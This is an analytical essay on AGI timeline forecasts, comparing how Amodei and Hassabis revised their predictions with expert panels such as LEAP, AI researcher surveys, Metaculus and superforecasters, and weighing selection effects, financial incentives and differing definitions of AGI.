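A forecaster can keep predicting AGI in two years even as the earlier predictions fail. Converting each prediction into a calendar date shows how the forecast changes.

| Date of statement | Amodei: powerful AI | Hassabis: AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | January 2027 to January 2028 | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| March 2025 (Amodei) and June 2025 (Hassabis) | March 2027 to March 2029 | 2030 to 2035 |
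| January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 | 2031 to 2036 |
| June 2026 (Amodei) and May 2026 (Hassabis) | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 (Hassabis) | | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In January 2025 Amodei said "two to three years", and in January 2026 he said "one to two", so his window had not changed. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a chart of how well-known forecasters have changed their minds, shows his forecast moving later during 2025. His March statement fits that, but by January 2026 he had returned to his original window.

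In March 2025, Amodei's forecast also differed from his company's. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, while Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations it would take two to four years, a range that started at Anthropic's date.

In June 2026 he still thought powerful AI was a year or two away, as he had in January. The earliest date in his forecast had therefore moved from January 2027 to the middle of that year, which is after Anthropic's own deadline. This looks like the familiar pattern in which a breakthrough is always expected soon.

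The slip is weak evidence against him, for two reasons. First, he became more confident, going from a "decent chance" in January to "likely", if the scaling laws held, in June. Second, a forecast window can move later even if the forecaster made no mistake. Suppose powerful AI had the same chance of arriving each month, with a 50% chance of arriving within 18 months. A forecaster who knew this would keep saying "18 months" until it arrived. Starting in January, the chance that it hadn't arrived by June would be about 82%, and by December about 65%.

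On the same assumptions, there is only a 12.5% chance that powerful AI would take more than four and a half years to arrive. If it still hadn't arrived by then, it would be much more reasonable to conclude that Amodei's estimate had been too short all along.

He said in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026". He gave only an earliest date, so the statement should not count for or against his record if 2026 ends without powerful AI.

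Between January and October 2026, Hassabis shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from 5–10 years to 2–3 years, which moved the middle of his range from about 2033 to 2029. He also said in January that there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Measured from that statement, his date moved earlier by about a year and a half instead of four years.

Over a longer period, however, he has nearly returned to his earlier forecast. In January 2025 he said that systems able to invent their own scientific hypotheses, his benchmark for AGI, were probably three to five years away. He then became more cautious for about a year, but his October 2026 estimate falls within that range.

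FutureSearch found the same movement among other forecasters. Many moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than many independent opinions would be, since they were all reacting to the same few models.

FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Hassabis expects to keep "updating nearer and nearer", as he put it in October, he should move his date now. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that he reacted too slowly to the evidence or that AI kept surprising him, but they don't show that the latest date is right. Forecasters can also overreact to a run of impressive models, as some may have done with the reasoning models of late 2024.

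Amodei and Hassabis now disagree much less than they did in January 2026, when the midpoints of their ranges were about six years apart. The midpoints of Amodei's June range and Hassabis's October range are less than a year and a half apart, mostly because Hassabis changed his forecast. For readers who trusted Hassabis as the more careful of the two, this is some evidence for Amodei's view. Legg's forecast is still 2028, which lies between theirs.

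### Seventy years of predictions

For most of the field's history, leading researchers have expected human-level AI soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

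The two predictions about particular abilities came true, but decades late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. Computers have helped with important proofs since the 1970s, but AI didn't clearly discover and prove major theorems with little human help until the 2020s. The predictions about general intelligence had failed completely by their deadlines, including Simon's twenty-year deadline of 1985.

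Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined several famous cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They found that experts were generally overconfident and judged timelines poorly, and that explicit models did better than intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

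One of their cases shows the risk of letting forecasters grade their own predictions. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions about 2009. Volunteers later made 531 judgements of them and rated 42% true or weakly true. Kurzweil himself had put the share at 86%. Amodei's "absolutely true" and OpenAI's announcement about its intern deserve the same caution because they are also self-assessments.

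This history is a good reason to doubt anyone's date for AGI, but a weaker reason to think AGI is far off. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from programs that worked on tiny problems and had no measured trend to rely on. Today's leaders have more than a decade of scaling laws and several years of time-horizon measurements. They also give much shorter deadlines than 15 to 25 years, so the public can find out whether the leaders were wrong while they are still in their jobs.

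Forecasts that extend a measured trend have done well recently. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Months before then, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, although the tasks it could complete 80% of the time were still much shorter than a working day.

The size of the errors has changed too. Simon and Newell predicted ten years for chess, but it took 39, almost four times as long. Amodei predicted six months for code, but it has taken at least 14, more than twice as long. In January 2026 he gave one to two years for powerful AI. If that forecast is short by the same factor as his forecast for code, powerful AI would arrive between about May 2028 and September 2030. A correction based on a single forecast is very rough, but it shows that someone who thinks Amodei's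 forecasts are habitually too early can still expect powerful AI fairly soon.

### Capabilities and social effects

The leaders have been better at predicting what AI will be able to do than how people will use it. The forecasts that succeeded, about novel insights, discoveries and the research intern, were all about capabilities. So was the forecast about code, which came closer to the truth within a year than its critics expected. Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce, the only important social forecast whose date has passed, was wrong for most kinds of work.

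Lab leaders have an advantage in forecasting capabilities because they see new models early and can direct money and staff towards a target such as the research intern. They have less of an advantage in forecasting how quickly AI will change an office or a hospital, because customers, regulators and other companies decide that. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 was also weaker on these changes than on capabilities.

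Altman made one social forecast that has held up, which was that life would go on mostly the same in the short run. That forecast had no deadline and was much easier to get right than one about the loss of half of entry-level jobs.

A forecast's breadth matters as much as whether it concerns capabilities or social effects. Musk's predictions were also about capabilities, but they failed because they required AI to be better than people at everything. Legg's and Anthropic's forecasts require something nearly as broad, so the successes with mathematics and code support those forecasts less than they first appear to.

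Amodei said at Davos that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. That period ends in January 2027, and the outcome will test both kinds of prediction, those about capability and those about jobs. Kahn reported the forecast as a prediction that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. But AI could reach the level Amodei described while companies still employed nearly as many engineers to choose what to build and check the results. The forecast would then be right about capability but wrong if read as a prediction about jobs.

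## How the leaders compare with expert surveys and forecasters

The lab leaders have too few resolved forecasts for anyone to know how far to trust their dates for AGI. People who don't run AI companies mostly expect it later, in some cases by decades. But some of their past forecasts greatly underestimated AI.

### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP polls 339 experts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

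The wave that asked about AGI ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. To meet its standard, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against 2025 human performance. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, rather than asking directly when AGI would exist. It also asked in which year the panel would agree, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. If it did happen, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and a date of 2047.

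These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so multiplying each of the experts' figures by 80% gives a rough overall probability:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability passes 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25%, 10% and 40% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panellists' overall estimates for AGI by 2039 are 15%, 8% and 40%, with a median of 15%.

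Even allowing for this, the panel disagrees very strongly with the lab leaders. Hassabis's October range ends in late 2029, and the panel gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within the ten years after that.

The panel is closer to the leaders on how much AI will matter. The same survey wave used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, compared with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

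Both groups had also raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Tasks, occupations and question wording

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The respondents' forecast for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their forecast for HLMI. Such a long gap is hard to justify because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation.

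Respondents may expect full automation to take longer because "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a doctor or a manager does in a year. Many probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from what the question brought to mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because firms must also deploy the machines. That explanation is less likely, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

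Sarma and colleagues say that different ways of asking about the same milestone can change the predicted date by 10 to 15 years. LEAP's question was about occupations, so a question about tasks might have produced an earlier date.

The researchers' answers also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Respondents to that survey were reacting to GPT-4-era models, so it is now much better evidence of how researchers answer such questions than of when AGI will arrive.

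Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, expect AGI much sooner. According to Sarma and colleagues, they once expected it in about 50 years, but by 2025 they expected it in about five, even on questions whose definition of AGI requires robotics.

| Who | When they answered | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
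| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 2050, if it arrives this century |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 2047, if it arrives this century |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2030 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition in every respect | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold |

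The Metaculus forecasters have no AI company to promote, and their forecast date is closer to Hassabis's than to LEAP's. But they choose to take part, and the site is popular in online communities where many people already expect AGI soon.

### How accurate the panels have been

LEAP's panellists also forecast the length of the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

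The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's rate before 2024. At the more recent rate of one doubling every three and a half to four months, the record would reach six to eight hours by the end of the year. The experts had therefore assumed a slowdown to the earlier rate, which did not happen.

Experts and superforecasters were probably even less accurate on a longer-range forecast. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The best models had probably reached that level by November 2026.

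AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the panel. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest problems in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly over the period. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was resolved in the first full year of that period.

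An older tournament shows the same bias. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks and competitions:

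| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score it reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
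| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' Brier score on the olympiad question was 0.95, almost the worst possible. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how good language models would become was likely to get all of them wrong. But the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

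Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Combining many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the combined forecasts showed no clear advantage over a simple program that extended the current trend. This is a good reason to use measured trends to forecast AI capabilities over the next year or two, but a weaker reason to use them to predict when AGI will arrive, because no existing measurement tracks AGI directly.

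The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Lab leaders and panelists who are right about benchmarks may therefore have no special insight into what happens decades later.

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, they gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by then. In LEAP's 2026 wave, their answers imply a chance of more than 40%. The two groups contained different people and the questions set different tests, but a change this large in four years suggests that their forecasts could easily change again.

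LEAP's panellists may have changed their forecasts since the spring. They answered before the release of GPT-6 Astra, before METR's report on Anthropic and before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hassabis brought his own date forward by about a year between May and October, so comparing his October forecast with LEAP's spring forecast slightly exaggerates the disagreement.

### A percentage with the wrong meaning

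The institute initially misreported one of LEAP's best-known early results. It had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments by itself. The average expert answered 23%, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would best match AI progress by 2030.

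titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why the difference matters. Suppose a panellist expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if progress is slower. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should then predict a vote share of about 35%. Someone who predicts a share of 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 5% chance.

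Nobody knows which question respondents thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, because the full question ran to three and a half pages. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism. It defended asking about votes because it can check a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also rightly pointed out that its main findings rest on many other questions. But the 23% figure isn't good evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

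The scenarios are also outdated. In the "slow" one, AI in 2030 would rarely produce new and workable solutions to difficult problems. By autumn 2026, AI was already doing better than that in mathematics.

A short summary can also leave out what forecasters think a milestone means. In February 2026 the institute's blog called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the institute's ForecastBench test was 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says many of them also thought a win would prove little. The test compares AI with a human score from 2024 and includes many questions about sports, weather and financial data. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a reason to play down AI forecasting, but the institute's full report included the same caveats.

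### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and, through a polling company, to 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers.

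Some of the gap may come from the way Anthropic ran the survey. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". These differences are too small to explain a gap of 52 percentage points. When the polling company repeated the survey in September, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

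The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Neither group predicted these figures directly. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.5%, so the assumptions in Anthropic's model probably account for much of the difference between 2.5% and 5.4%.

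The survey shows that Amodei's optimism about AI capabilities is normal at Anthropic, but not whether the staff are right. They might know more than the public, have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, or be influenced by the money they could make.

### What insiders know

Lab leaders see new models early, which is a good reason to move towards their view of what AI will be able to do in the next six to twelve months, but a much weaker reason to accept their dates for AGI. Early access puts them only a few months ahead, while they and LEAP's experts disagree by about twenty years. The leaders also can't see models that nobody has built yet. When OpenAI forecast that AI would make significant discoveries in 2028 or later, it had better information than almost anyone about the models that went on to make them in 2026.

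Insiders also use AI much more than most people. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Output per person rose in coding, sales and contract processing. Of the Anthropic staff who use AI at work, 59% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of all Americans who use AI at work.

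This experience could give insiders an early view of what other workplaces will look like. But Anthropic does much of its work in software, employs people who are unusually keen on AI, and has arranged its work around its own product. Its staff are also limited by how much agent output they can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Insiders' experience is therefore better evidence of what AI can do than of how quickly a hospital or a bank could use it.

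### Who becomes an insider

People who expect AGI soon are much more likely to start an AI company or join one. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 expect AGI within five years. If 30% of those 1,000 join an AI lab and only 1% of the others do, the lab will have 300 people who expect AGI within five years and 90 who don't. About 77% of its staff will expect AGI soon, even though none of them learned anything new by working there.

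Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. A company founded on that belief would attract people who expect very powerful AI. The agreement among so many insiders therefore adds little evidence that they are right, and estimates should move back towards the outside forecasts.

But selection can't explain why the same person changes a forecast. Hassabis has led DeepMind since 2010, and in 2026 he moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date. That revision is better evidence than the fact that the head of an AI company believes in AGI.

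In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry gave similar answers. Only about 8% of the comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance. Working in the industry therefore doesn't seem to be enough to give someone a short timeline. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the results are weak evidence about the views of the labs' own staff.

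Selection can bias expert panels too. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions about politics and world events, where expecting little change is usually accurate. The same expectation could make them slow to accept a steep trend, as they were with the mathematics olympiad. A reader who discounts insiders' forecasts because of selection should also move the superforecasters' dates somewhat earlier.

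### Money at stake

Lab leaders have a strong financial reason to say that AGI is near. A securities filing of November 2, 2026, reported by Fortune, disclosed that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, covering the commitments would take about 13 years of revenue, so investors have to believe that the business will grow enormously.

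Commitments this large could also make it harder for Amodei to change his mind in public. If he said that powerful AI was fifteen years away, investors might doubt that the company could pay for its data centres. Forecasts made after a company signs such contracts therefore deserve more suspicion than earlier ones.

Anthropic's spending is also evidence that it believes what it says. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as a useful signal because people who are wrong lose money. But Anthropic's investments could pay off without AGI, since AI that could do a large share of office work under supervision might earn enough. The spending is therefore better evidence of confidence in useful AI than in AGI.

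The leaders' financial interests are a reason to expect AGI later than they predict, especially when a leader uses a vague definition or gives no probability. The adjustment should be modest, because Kokotajlo, who gave up a job at OpenAI and has no AI model to sell, expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He may have been selected for his beliefs, as other insiders were, but a wish to attract investors can't explain his forecast.

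### Whether the warnings are marketing

The leaders warn that AI could put half of new graduates out of work or escape human control. Few companies advertise a product this way, which is a reason to doubt the claim by some critics that the leaders' forecasts are advertising. Amodei has said that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" (Fortune, 2025).

Critics can answer that when lab leaders warn about AI, they also advertise its power to customers and investors. Regulation could be harder for small competitors to afford, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead. These suspicions are reasonable when leaders call for new laws, but they are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to delay its own training by at least six weeks, since its competitors could use that time to catch up.

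The warnings therefore make it more likely that the leaders sincerely expect very powerful AI soon, but not that their dates are right. Simon and Minsky were presumably sincere too, and their predictions were wrong.

### How much the definitions explain

LEAP's milestone would probably come some time after a lab first built a system with the necessary abilities. The company would have to sell the system, running it would have to be cheap enough, and most of the panel would have to agree that it was better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. Weakness in just one of these occupations could delay the milestone. Comparing LEAP's forecast with the leaders' therefore requires moving LEAP's date earlier, perhaps by several years.

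Different definitions of AGI help reconcile LEAP's forecasts with OpenAI's. Brockman's definition allows uneven abilities, so AGI could exist in 2026 by his definition and still be many years away by LEAP's.

Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between LEAP and Hassabis. His standard for AGI is matching the best scientists and artists in history, which is harder than beating nine out of ten professionals, yet he expects it about twenty years sooner than the LEAP forecast. Most of that disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve.
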